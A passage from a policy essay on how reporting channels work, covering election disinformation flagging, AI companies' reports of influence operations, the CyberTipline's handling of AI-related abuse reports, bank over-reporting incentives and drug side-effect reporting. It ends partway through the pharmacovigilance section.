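Reports about whole networks of accounts may work better. Democracy Reporting International's *Report September 2025* (2025) describes 606 inauthentic TikTok accounts the group found in Germany, Romania and Poland, many of them posing as politicians or parties. The group reported them through the system, and TikTok removed 414 (68%). Germany's national regulator also took the useful step of rehearsing possible incidents with the large platforms before the country's early election in February 2025.

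Moldova is outside the EU, so EDMO had to arrange a temporary version for the country's presidential election and referendum in October 2024. EDMO says Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft took part. It set up a similar mechanism for the 2025 parliamentary election. Such a channel can evidently be set up for a single election, but it then depends on each company's goodwill.

In Hungary in 2026, Meta responded to reports about political advertising in less than a day on average, and in one to two hours on election day, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap*. A day is fast enough for an advertisement that appears three weeks before the vote, but not for one that appears the evening before. Meta had the highest removal rate of the three platforms in the study.

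### Tips from the public and orders from a court

In India, much election content spreads through WhatsApp, where encryption prevents the company and the authorities from reading private messages, so they depend on recipients to report deceptive content. In March 2024, before the general election, a group of Indian fact-checkers opened the Deepfakes Analysis Unit with support from Meta. Anyone could forward a suspicious recording or video to its WhatsApp number. Analysts examined it with detection software, consulted outside experts on difficult cases, and replied with their conclusion.

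This service can correct the person who asked, and the unit can publish its findings for everyone else. But the unit cannot trace the private messages that carried the fake or delete the copies. Careful analysis also takes time, and a forwarded video can reach many more people before the unit answers.

Brazil relies on binding orders and penalties. In October 2022, between the two rounds of its presidential election, the country's electoral court gave platforms two hours to remove content after an order. From two days before the vote until three days after, they had one hour. A platform that missed the deadline faced a fine of 100,000 to 150,000 reais (roughly $19,000 to $28,000 at the time) for each further hour. In 2024 the court also banned deepfakes from campaign material, and a candidate who breaks the ban can lose office.

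These orders are fast, and they at least come from a court that gives written reasons and can be held to them. But a one-hour deadline leaves a platform almost no time to object, and the 2022 rules let the court's president extend an order to identical posts without a new complaint. If the court wrongly orders a post removed on the eve of the vote, an appeal the following week comes too late to inform voters.

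### What AI companies report

AI companies can contribute information that platforms lack. A company whose software produced a fake may be able to identify who made it and what else that person has made, even if the fake spreads on services the company does not control. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. State investigators traced the calls through telephone companies. ElevenLabs, whose software had apparently produced the voice, suspended the user responsible.

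The following month, 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, TikTok and X. They promised to try to detect such content, respond appropriately and share what they learned with each other. The accord covered audio, video and images but not text. It set no deadline, did not require companies to notify any authority, and included no penalty for breaking a promise. Microsoft also opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves.

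The deceptive content that AI companies have reported includes text. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, mostly to write and translate comments and articles. The operations came from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. In August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote about the US election while posing as both conservatives and progressives. Most of the operation's posts received few or no likes or comments. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and to decide when each should comment or share. None of that operation's content went viral.

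These reports suggest that AI made influence operations cheaper without giving them a large audience. The reports may understate the problem, since a company can only report the operations it finds, and clumsy ones are easier to find. A company also has an interest in showing that it stopped operations before they did harm.

The reports give less detail about who received a warning. In the Iranian case, OpenAI said it had shared information with government, campaigns and other companies, but it did not name the agencies or give the date. OpenAI had relied on Microsoft's earlier findings about the same group, so sharing between companies worked, but outsiders cannot judge whether officials were told early enough to warn anyone.

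### Whether official flagging is censorship

Critics argue that a government request always carries some pressure. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority, accuses CISA of pressuring platforms to act against lawful speech without authority from Congress. A platform may fear that refusing will hurt it in an antitrust case or a vote on new regulation, even if nobody mentions either. People usually had no way of knowing that officials had flagged their posts.

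Defenders reply that the platforms decided for themselves. Poynter (2022) quotes the Election Integrity Partnership making this point and notes that the partnership had invited both parties' national committees to submit tickets. The partnership lists the Democratic committee among the groups that did, but not the Republican one, so an open invitation may not be enough to make a channel look neutral. Free Press, an advocacy group, argues that officials should be able to give platforms facts about foreign interference, election integrity and incitement to violence.

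The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials over the removal of posts about COVID-19 and elections. An appeals court found that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced platforms. It found that CISA had "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions without coercing them, which it also considered unconstitutional.

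In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that officials would probably cause a platform to restrict their posts again. That required a link between a particular official, platform, topic and user. The plaintiffs mostly could not show such a link even for past restrictions. Platforms had begun restricting many of the posts before officials contacted them, and had sometimes refused officials' requests. One plaintiff pointed to a CISA spreadsheet that listed an article from his website, but it showed that the partnership, not CISA, had flagged the article, and it did not show whether Twitter had acted.

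In *Murthy*, the Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. It had ruled a month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The Court left open whether officials may strongly encourage companies to do so without threatening them, and it expressly took no view on the appeals court's test.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional" and warned that a sophisticated campaign of coercion might now succeed. But he focused on angry White House messages to Facebook about vaccines, not on forwarded complaints about elections. Those complaints look much less coercive, because they came with a promise not to retaliate and platforms took no visible action on most of the partnership's links. The critics have a better case about secrecy, because outsiders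 could not see which posts officials had flagged, so even harmless requests were easy to suspect.

The lawsuit ended with a settlement in March 2026. The settlement prohibits CISA and two health agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The agencies can still give companies information that "the companies are free to use as they wish". The settlement protects only the plaintiffs' accounts, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. CISA could therefore probably still legally forward a complaint with its old disclaimer.

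Europe has had a similar argument, even though officials cannot use its system. MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to a college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed, objected that the Commission funds many of the groups that send reports, according to a statement in Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on disinformation ahead of Hungary elections* (2026). The day before Hungary's vote, the US House Judiciary Committee sent the Commission a letter calling the system a tool for censoring Orbán's supporters, according to EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next*. EDMO rejects the charge but concedes in its *Weekly Pulse* (2026) that secrecy helped the critics. It blames the platforms for the secrecy because they had insisted on sharing as little as possible.

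### The American closures of 2025

The Trump administration closed most of the federal channels in 2025. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had exchanged information with technology companies about foreign operations. CISA stopped funding the EI-ISAC and put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office that tracked foreign disinformation, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to a centre that did similar work.

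Critics had objected to officials asking platforms to remove posts, but these closures ended much more than that. The EI-ISAC also warned election offices about cyberattacks, and the FBI task force could receive an AI company's report about a foreign network without asking the company to delete anything. AI companies lost the recipients for their own reports, which raise fewer free-speech concerns than officials' requests to platforms.

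Before the midterms of November 2026, election officials could still use each platform's ordinary reporting tools and report suspected crimes to the FBI or state prosecutors. A sister organisation of the EI-ISAC still served state and local governments, but the Center for Internet Security had begun charging for membership in June 2025. The fee is a particular obstacle for small counties, which are also the least likely to have contacts at a technology company.

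Officials could also correct false claims publicly without any action by a platform. One senior state official quoted by KRDO in 2024 saw value in several levels of government calling a claim false. Stephen Richer, a Republican election official in Arizona who had received violent threats for defending the 2020 result, doubted that federal rebuttals would achieve much. A correction may not reach the people who saw the fake, and it can spread a rumour that few had noticed.

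### Designing an election channel

Organisers should verify senders before the channel opens. A forged complaint from a "county clerk" could get a true post removed, and the fake official websites of 2020 suggest that someone would try. Each election office could register a named contact and a secure address months in advance. It should be able to report only what it has special knowledge of, such as false voting dates or an imitation of its own staff, which would have ruled out the Loudoun County complaint.

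The EU's scope is wider. EDMO's (2026) guidelines for its members allow reports about disinformation on topics such as migration and the economy, but exclude politicians' public statements. Claims about those topics are often harder to check than a polling date, and people disagree about them more. A narrower scope would miss some harmful campaigns but would make the channel easier to defend, particularly where officials can use it.

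EDMO also tells members to use neutral language, to explain why they are reporting something without asking for a particular action, and to publish a list of their notifications. After the vote, members should publish how many notifications they sent and how each platform responded. The guidelines are not binding, but EDMO says its members followed them in Hungary, Malta and Cyprus. The lists need not identify every post. To protect staff from harassment, they also omit which organisation within a local network sent a report. An independent auditor could hold the full record and check whether senders favoured one party.

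Officials should not be able to use the channel to compel removal. If they think a post is illegal, they can go to court, where the other side can answer. The Senate committee's report also proposes letting platforms report government pressure. This would be a useful safeguard if someone outside the agency concerned received the complaints.

Fixed opening and closing dates keep an emergency channel from becoming permanent. They would prevent messages like the one CISA sent Facebook in February 2021, three months after the election. But the EU's limit of one week after the vote would be too short in the United States, where false claims about the 2020 count continued until Congress met to certify the result in January. A U.S. channel could instead close when the result becomes final.

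AI companies also need someone to report to, and a federal agency under a president whose party is on the ballot may not be the best choice. A company that finds a foreign operation could send the same notice at the same time to the chief election officials of the affected states, both parties' campaigns and the platforms carrying the content. No single recipient could then bury the warning, and neither campaign would have to rely on its opponent to hear about it. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the notice should describe the operation without including users' private conversations. Threats against election workers should go to the police instead.

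## How too many reports overwhelm the recipient

The Election Integrity Partnership had to work longer days to handle 639 tickets in 2020. By contrast, the main US channel for reports of online child abuse received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. In both of these larger systems, the law requires companies to report and penalises them for failing to do so, but not for sending useless reports, so cautious companies report too much. AI companies already report child abuse material, and a legal duty to report violent users would give them the same incentive to over-report.

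### From a company to the police

The CyberTipline opened in 1998 and belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit funded mostly by the US government. American companies that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must report it there. Since 2024 they have also had to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child with sexual intent. They don't have to look for any of this, so the number of reports depends heavily on how hard each company looks. Facebook filed 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple filed 267, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024).

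Suppose a man in Ohio uploads an image of abuse to a chatbot and asks it to alter the image. The report would typically go through five steps:

1. **Detection.** The company's software computes the file's hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and finds it on a list of known abuse images.
2. **Report.** The company sends NCMEC the file, the account details, the time of the upload and the internet address it came from. It can tick a box to show that an employee has viewed the file.
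3. **Sorting.** NCMEC traces the internet address to Ohio, looks for connected reports and decides whether the police have enough information to act. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, staff mark the report as urgent.
4. **Police triage.** One of 61 regional task forces receives the report. An officer investigates it, passes it to a local department or closes it.
5. **Investigation.** Officers get the man's name from his internet provider, search his home and examine his devices.

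According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, staff marked about 53,000 reports as urgent that year, or one in 400. The table shows how the total has changed.

| Year | All reports | Reports connected with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 million | Not counted |
| 2017 | 10.2 million | Not counted |
| 2020 | 21.8 million | Not counted |
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
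| 2025 | 21.3 million | 1.5 million |

NCMEC had begun letting companies bundle many reports of the same viral image into one, so the drop in reports in 2024 does not mean that abuse fell by almost half. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents that year.

Most reports concern people outside the United States, but American police still receive far more than they can investigate. The task forces received about 909,000 reports in 2023 and $40.8 million in federal funding, or roughly $45 per report. A single detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, about eight every working day. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that even ten more detectives might not be enough, because each case also needs people to carry out searches, interview witnesses and examine devices.

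### Reports from AI companies

Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides most of the others by what happened:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user altering or otherwise using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| An unclear connection with AI | More than 133,000 |
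| A user trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, but none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated material. The company had scanned its training data, some of which comes from the public web, and reported apparent matches with known abuse images. NCMEC's form has only one box for generative AI, and companies tick it for many different reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the press took the 485,000 reports as evidence of a flood of AI-made images. A press release for a US Senate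 bill repeated the claim. The public did not learn what Amazon's reports contained until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

NCMEC found Amazon's reports almost useless. They identified no offender or victim, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not include the image or its hash. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, as saying that Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information". No survey of police officers about these reports seems to exist, but an officer could do little with them.

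Many of the reports were also false alarms, because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to catch anything that might be a match. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon says it takes a cautious approach to training data and that these scans cannot provide as much detail as its consumer services. This explanation is partly fair, since there was no user to identify. A loose threshold also makes sense for deleting training data, because losing some innocent photographs does little harm. But Amazon could have used a stricter threshold for reporting, and included each image's web address so that NCMEC could ask the host to remove it. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

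OpenAI's reports have risen too, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a 69% increase. Abuse on its services did not necessarily grow at the same rate. OpenAI notes that one user or file can lead to several reports and that it also counts follow-ups to serious cases. Its audience grew over the same period, and its detection may have improved.

At the 2026 rate, OpenAI files about 63,000 CyberTipline reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of users it referred to the police in the third quarter. One reason for the gap is that OpenAI must report child sexual abuse material but can choose whether to report a threat of violence. Recognising a known image is also usually easier than judging whether somebody means a threat.

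*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures are better evidence that AI-made material is increasing than a count of ticked boxes.

### Why officers cannot rank the reports

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. They concluded that the volume of reports was only part of the problem. An officer may receive two reports that each describe a person uploading one image, and be unable to tell from them that one will lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is still abusing. In one case, a report about a single image led to the arrest of five people, one of whom was selling his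 own son for abuse.

Officers therefore rely on rough signs. Many prioritise people whose names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or people in positions of trust, such as teachers. One interviewee argued that people unknown to the police might deserve more attention, because nobody knows how dangerous they are.

Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to a child being rescued or a blackmailed child getting help. At that rate, a detective's 2,000 reports a year would include 76 such cases. These figures are rough, but they show why nobody wants to discard reports at random.

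Better information from companies would make the reports easier to rank. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's reports could account for up to half of those, but NCMEC also named 11 other companies, including xAI, Character Technologies and Zoom, that had the same problem in most of their reports. Other reports concern old images that people share as tasteless jokes or out of outrage. The form has a box for marking these, but companies often leave it blank, so an officer may have to process a report that will not lead to a prosecution.

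Companies also leave their suspicions out of reports. One officer often received reports about accounts that seemed to have been hacked, but he felt obliged to investigate the original owners because the company never mentioned hacking. Some companies avoid sharing suspicions in case a mistake damages a prosecution. Another company includes its own assessment and repeatedly advises officers to verify it, and officers find its reports exceptionally helpful. An AI company that refers a user to the police could also include its assessment, for example by noting that a violent conversation may be part of a novel.

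Delay made triage even harder. At the time of the study, companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and many had already deleted it when an officer asked for more. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024.

### Whether a person viewed the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so officers usually need a warrant to open someone's private files. The amendment does not normally apply to private companies. If an employee opens a customer's file on the company's own initiative, police can look at the same file without a warrant, but they need one to search further than the employee did.

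Two court decisions have made this rule important for the CyberTipline. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so it needed a warrant to open an email and attachments that the email provider had not opened. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had viewed those files. Two other appeals courts had decided that police could open files without a warrant after such a match, so whether police need one depends on where the case is heard.

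If the company doesn't tick a box to show that an employee viewed a file, NCMEC leaves it closed, and an officer may need a warrant to see what it shows. The interviewees knew of no judge who had refused such a warrant, but each application takes time, so officers cannot quickly look through a batch of reports for the worst images. Some federal officers seek a warrant even when the box is ticked, because some companies tick it if anyone has ever viewed the same image. Employees have a good reason not to open every file, since repeated exposure to abuse imagery can harm them.

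The Fourth Amendment also limits what the law can demand, because if Congress required companies to search for abuse material, courts could treat them as government agents and throw out the evidence they found. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the same concern makes NCMEC reluctant to put advice on good reporting in writing, so new staff at a platform often have to learn from other companies.

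AI companies should expect similar arguments about conversations. If a trained employee reads a conversation before the company refers the user to the police, the police may avoid a dispute over whether they can read it. A law requiring companies to scan every conversation for threats might make the resulting evidence harder to use in court.

### How banks learned to over-report

American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. Money launderers avoid these reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, so in 1996 the government introduced the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when something looks wrong to it. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot work out exactly how to avoid a report.

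Financial firms filed fewer than 700,000 of these reports in 2004. They filed 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* puts the next fiscal year's total at 4.8 million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower figure, 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024. The sources probably count slightly different things, but both counts are rising. Part of the growth since 2004 is because more kinds of business now have to report.

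Fear of penalties may explain some of the rest. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that a bank can face a large fine for failing to report money laundering, but no fine for reporting an innocent customer. One such customer was Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. Takáts, an economist, built a model of what happens next:

1. A customer makes a transfer, which may or may not be money laundering.
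2. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a strong or weak sign of laundering, but never certainty.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it time. The report does not convey how strong the sign was.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If investigators prove that the transfer was laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine.

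These invented numbers fit the model. Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. The bank sees a strong sign of laundering in 260 transfers, including 80 of the 100 laundering transfers, and a weak sign in the other 740, including the remaining 20. Investigators can check 185 transfers. If the bank reports only the transfers with a strong sign, investigators check 148 of the 260 reported transfers and 37 of the 740 unreported ones. They have to check some unreported transfers because otherwise the bank would never face a fine for failing to report.

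The bank reports a transfer if

*p × i × F > c*

where *p* is the chance that the transfer is laundering, *i* is the chance that investigators check it if the bank stays silent, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report. For a transfer with a weak sign, *p* is 20 ÷ 740, or 2.7%, and *i* is 37 ÷ 740, or 5%. If a report costs $100, the bank will report even the weak signs once the fine exceeds $74,000. At the other extreme, a very low fine makes it cheaper for the bank not to monitor transfers at all. The table assumes that monitoring costs $10 per transfer.

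| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 18 or 19 |
| $50,000 | Reports strong signs | 260 | 46 or 47 |
| $100,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 18 or 19 |

With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, so the reports don't help investigators choose which ones to check. Investigators catch no more launderers than they would with no reports, even though the bank has paid to monitor and report every transfer. The higher fine has therefore cut the number of launderers caught by more than half.

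The government could fix this by lowering the fine or by charging the bank for each report. With the fine still at $100,000, staying silent about a weak sign costs the bank an average of $135. A $50 charge would raise the cost of a report to $150, so the bank would stop reporting weak signs. It would still report strong ones, because staying silent about those would cost it about $1,540 on average.

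The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes more, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to get caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report. If investigators checked 10% of unreported transfers in the example instead of 5%, the highest fine that avoids over-reporting would fall from $74,000 to $37,000. Lawmakers tend to do the opposite after a disaster, raising fines and investigating more at the same time.

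### How well the model fits

Takáts found that US fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. This fits the model but does not prove it, because prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. For example, many federal investigators moved to terrorism cases after September 2001.

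Evidence from Italy suggests that more pressure does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Too much pressure could still make reports worse if Italian banks had been reporting too little before the inspections. In the example above, raising the fine from $2,000 to $50,000 makes the reports far more useful, and only a further rise makes them less useful.

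In the model, a report also cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. Real reports include a written account, and an AI company could state how confident it is. That would help, but a company that feared a fine for playing down a real threat might mark every report as urgent. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later check what the bank knew. AI companies keep logs of conversations and of their models' actions, so a regulator could check whether a decision not to report was reasonable at the time. The regulator could then punish only careless decisions instead of every missed case, which would give companies less reason to report everything.

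### What happens to the banks' reports

Investigators rarely tell a bank what they did with a suspicious activity report, so it is hard to measure how many reports are useful. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, notes that only 11.7% of criminal investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency, began with a suspicious activity report.

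Both figures leave out investigators who search the reports later. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that IRS-CI investigators searched the banks' reports in 94% of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year, making more than 3.9 million searches. A report that nobody opened when it arrived may help two years later, when its subject becomes a suspect. The 94% figure includes searches that returned nothing, so it shows that investigators consider the archive worth searching, but not how often they found something useful.

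This is the best argument against strict limits on reporting, and it applies to violent users of chatbots too. Police in Tumbler Ridge, for example, might have found even a low-priority report from OpenAI before another visit to the shooter's home. But a searchable archive can't help stop an attack planned for next week unless somebody has a reason to look up the person. It also keeps innocent people's conversations in police files, possibly for years, so it would be important to limit how long police keep unconfirmed reports.

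### Whether software can sort the reports

Automated triage makes large volumes more manageable. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies reported to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique. NCMEC's software recognises files that its staff have already labelled, so analysts can concentrate on new ones, which are more likely to show a child in current danger. AI models could also read long reports, link accounts that belong to the same person and flag signs of urgency.

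Software cannot rank two reports that contain the same information unless it adds something, such as police records or evidence that a suspect is sharing other abuse files. Several companies already sell tools that help police add this kind of information. According to Grossman and colleagues, NCMEC has moved more slowly because of privacy concerns and because technology companies hire away its technical staff. It also can't use software to inspect files that the law prevents it from opening.

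Better sorting of reports does not add investigators. One interviewee said that a platform can detect and report a user in milliseconds, but an investigation takes months. Automation also makes it easier to send reports. Amazon's AI division went from sending 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. It is usually more sensible to automate review at the company, before it sends anything, as Anthropic did with its test transcripts, because the company has the surrounding data and can correct its own detector.

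### Remedies

Companies should have to include in their reports the facts investigators need most, when the companies have them. For the CyberTipline, these are information about the offender and victim, the internet address of the upload, the time, and the file or chat itself. US law currently lets the company decide what to include in a report. Requiring a company to pass on facts it already has seems less likely to make it a government agent than requiring it to search for new ones.

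The questions must also be specific. NCMEC could replace its single box for generative AI with separate ones for AI-made images, attempts to create them and abuse material found in training data. But a better form would not be enough. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising the form over several years, but that the quality of reports will still depend on what companies put in them.

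A company can bundle reports about the same viral image, user or incident so that officers don't open the same case repeatedly. The bundle should still list every account involved, because one of the thousands of people who shared an image may also be abusing a child. An AI company whose agents exploited the same flaw on 50 websites could likewise send the authorities one report listing the sites, and notify each site separately.

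Companies can also combine what they know before they report. US law allows financial firms to share information about possible money laundering with each other. In the 2024 fiscal year, 48,223 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing, only about 1% of the total (FinCEN, 2025).

**Feedback.** FinCEN (2026) publishes advice on current threats and trends in the reports it receives, but a bank cannot learn from this which of its own reports were useful. The IRS announced a programme in March 2025 to give banks more feedback. NCMEC can often tell a company that its reports lack information, but not which ones helped a child, because police do not have to tell NCMEC what became of a report. A recipient could follow up a random sample of a few hundred reports from each large company and send the company the results. This would take much less work than replying to every report and would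 let each company estimate its precision.

NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack information, and publishes the names of the worst. Of the 12 companies it named for 2025, three, including Amazon and xAI, had improved significantly by early 2026. Public criticism may have helped, at least for Amazon, which had received a lot of bad press by then.

Takáts's charge per report would suit the CyberTipline less well than it suits banks. Nearly a quarter of the companies registered with the CyberTipline are based outside the United States and report voluntarily, so a charge might lead them to stop reporting. It would also be hard to defend if it discouraged a small company from reporting a child in danger. A regulator could instead fine large companies that repeatedly leave out required information they have, or that send automated reports without measuring how many are false alarms.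 An honest report that turns out to be wrong should not count against a company. Otherwise AI companies would hesitate to report users like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose intentions nobody could be sure of in advance.

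## How drug regulators find real dangers in unreliable reports

A doctor who reports that a patient fell ill after taking a drug usually can't tell whether the drug caused the illness. Drug regulators can still use such reports because they don't need each one to be right. They collect reports from thousands of doctors and patients and look for an illness that appears unusually often in reports about one drug. This practice, called pharmacovigilance, could also help regulators learn from AI incident reports that prove little on their own.

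Drug side-effect reporting grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately noticed the link. McBride wrote to The Lancet to ask whether other doctors had seen similar cases, because no office existed to connect them. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark set up the first national reporting systems later in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization started an international programme.

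Regulators need such reports because clinical trials are too small to reliably detect rare reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing even once in a trial of 3,000 patients. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will have that reaction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cover vaccines, medical devices, food and tobacco as well as drugs. In March 2026, the FDA began moving all seven databases into one system. The EU's database received more than 1.7 million reports in 2024, 63% of them from outside the European Economic Area, according to NIHS's *医薬品安全性情報* (2025), a Japanese bulletin on drug safety. Pooling reports across borders helps because a rare reaction may affect only two or three patients in a small country.

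### What makes a report valid

Doctors and patients can report to the regulator or to the drug's maker. In the United States they can generally choose whether to report a drug reaction at all, but the maker must pass on what it hears. A report needs only four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspected drug
- a suspected reaction

A patient can be "identifiable" without the regulator learning their name. An age, a sex or a set of initials can be enough to show that the patient exists and to help staff spot duplicates. A pharmacist who writes that a 60-year-old woman had a seizure while taking a certain drug has supplied all four elements, but someone who writes online that the drug "gives people seizures" has not. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* introduces an updated international guideline that clarifies how companies should handle newer sources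 such as social media and patient support programmes.

People who report a reaction don't have to show that the drug caused it. The US rule for drugs on sale, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any harmful event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Each doctor sees only a few of the people who take a drug. If 100 doctors each dismiss a stroke as bad luck, the regulator never receives the 100 reports that might have shown a pattern.

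Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, made this mistake. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) describes a consumer who had a disabling stroke while taking another of the company's drugs, liraglutide. The company rejected the report because the consumer thought the stroke was unrelated. It also rejected a report of a man's death because the report supposedly lacked a patient identifier, but FDA's inspectors found one in the original records. The company received a report of suicidal thoughts on 9 December 2024 but did not medically review it until February, and the report reached FDA 58 days after the company received it. Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals*.

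Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026) notes that FDA did not say whether the drugs had caused the deaths. Novo Nordisk (2026) responded that it had taken steps to address the inspectors' findings and would continue to do so. But the company had known about part of the problem since April 2024. It found in its own investigation that its procedure for rejecting "unrelated" events followed foreign rules but not American ones. It closed the investigation in December 2024 without confirming that it had sent FDA all the missing reports.

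AI companies subject to several reporting laws could make the same error by basing one worldwide procedure on the narrowest definition. To notice the error, a regulator would need access to the companies' original records, as FDA's inspectors had.

### Which reports are urgent

How fast a drug company must report an adverse event depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, a lasting disability or a birth defect. It can also be serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, if the label lists only raised liver enzymes, death of liver tissue is unexpected.

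Drugs in clinical trials have separate rules, which eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets out.

| | Drug on sale | Drug in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company need evidence of a causal link? | No | Yes |
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days after first hearing of it | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies |
| Unexpected, and fatal or life-threatening | The same 15 days | 7 days after first hearing of it |
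| Other events | Every three months for three years, then yearly | Annual report |

In a trial, the company needs evidence of a link before it reports because it is better able to find that evidence. It knows how many people took the drug and can often compare them with people who did not. Once the drug is on sale, nobody has such a clear comparison, so the FDA asks for reports first and looks for causes afterwards.

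The 15-day deadline in trials starts only when the company decides that an event qualifies, so a slow decision delays the report without breaking the deadline. For deaths and life-threatening reactions, where delay could lead to another participant's death, the seven-day deadline starts when the company first receives the information.

### Looking for a pattern

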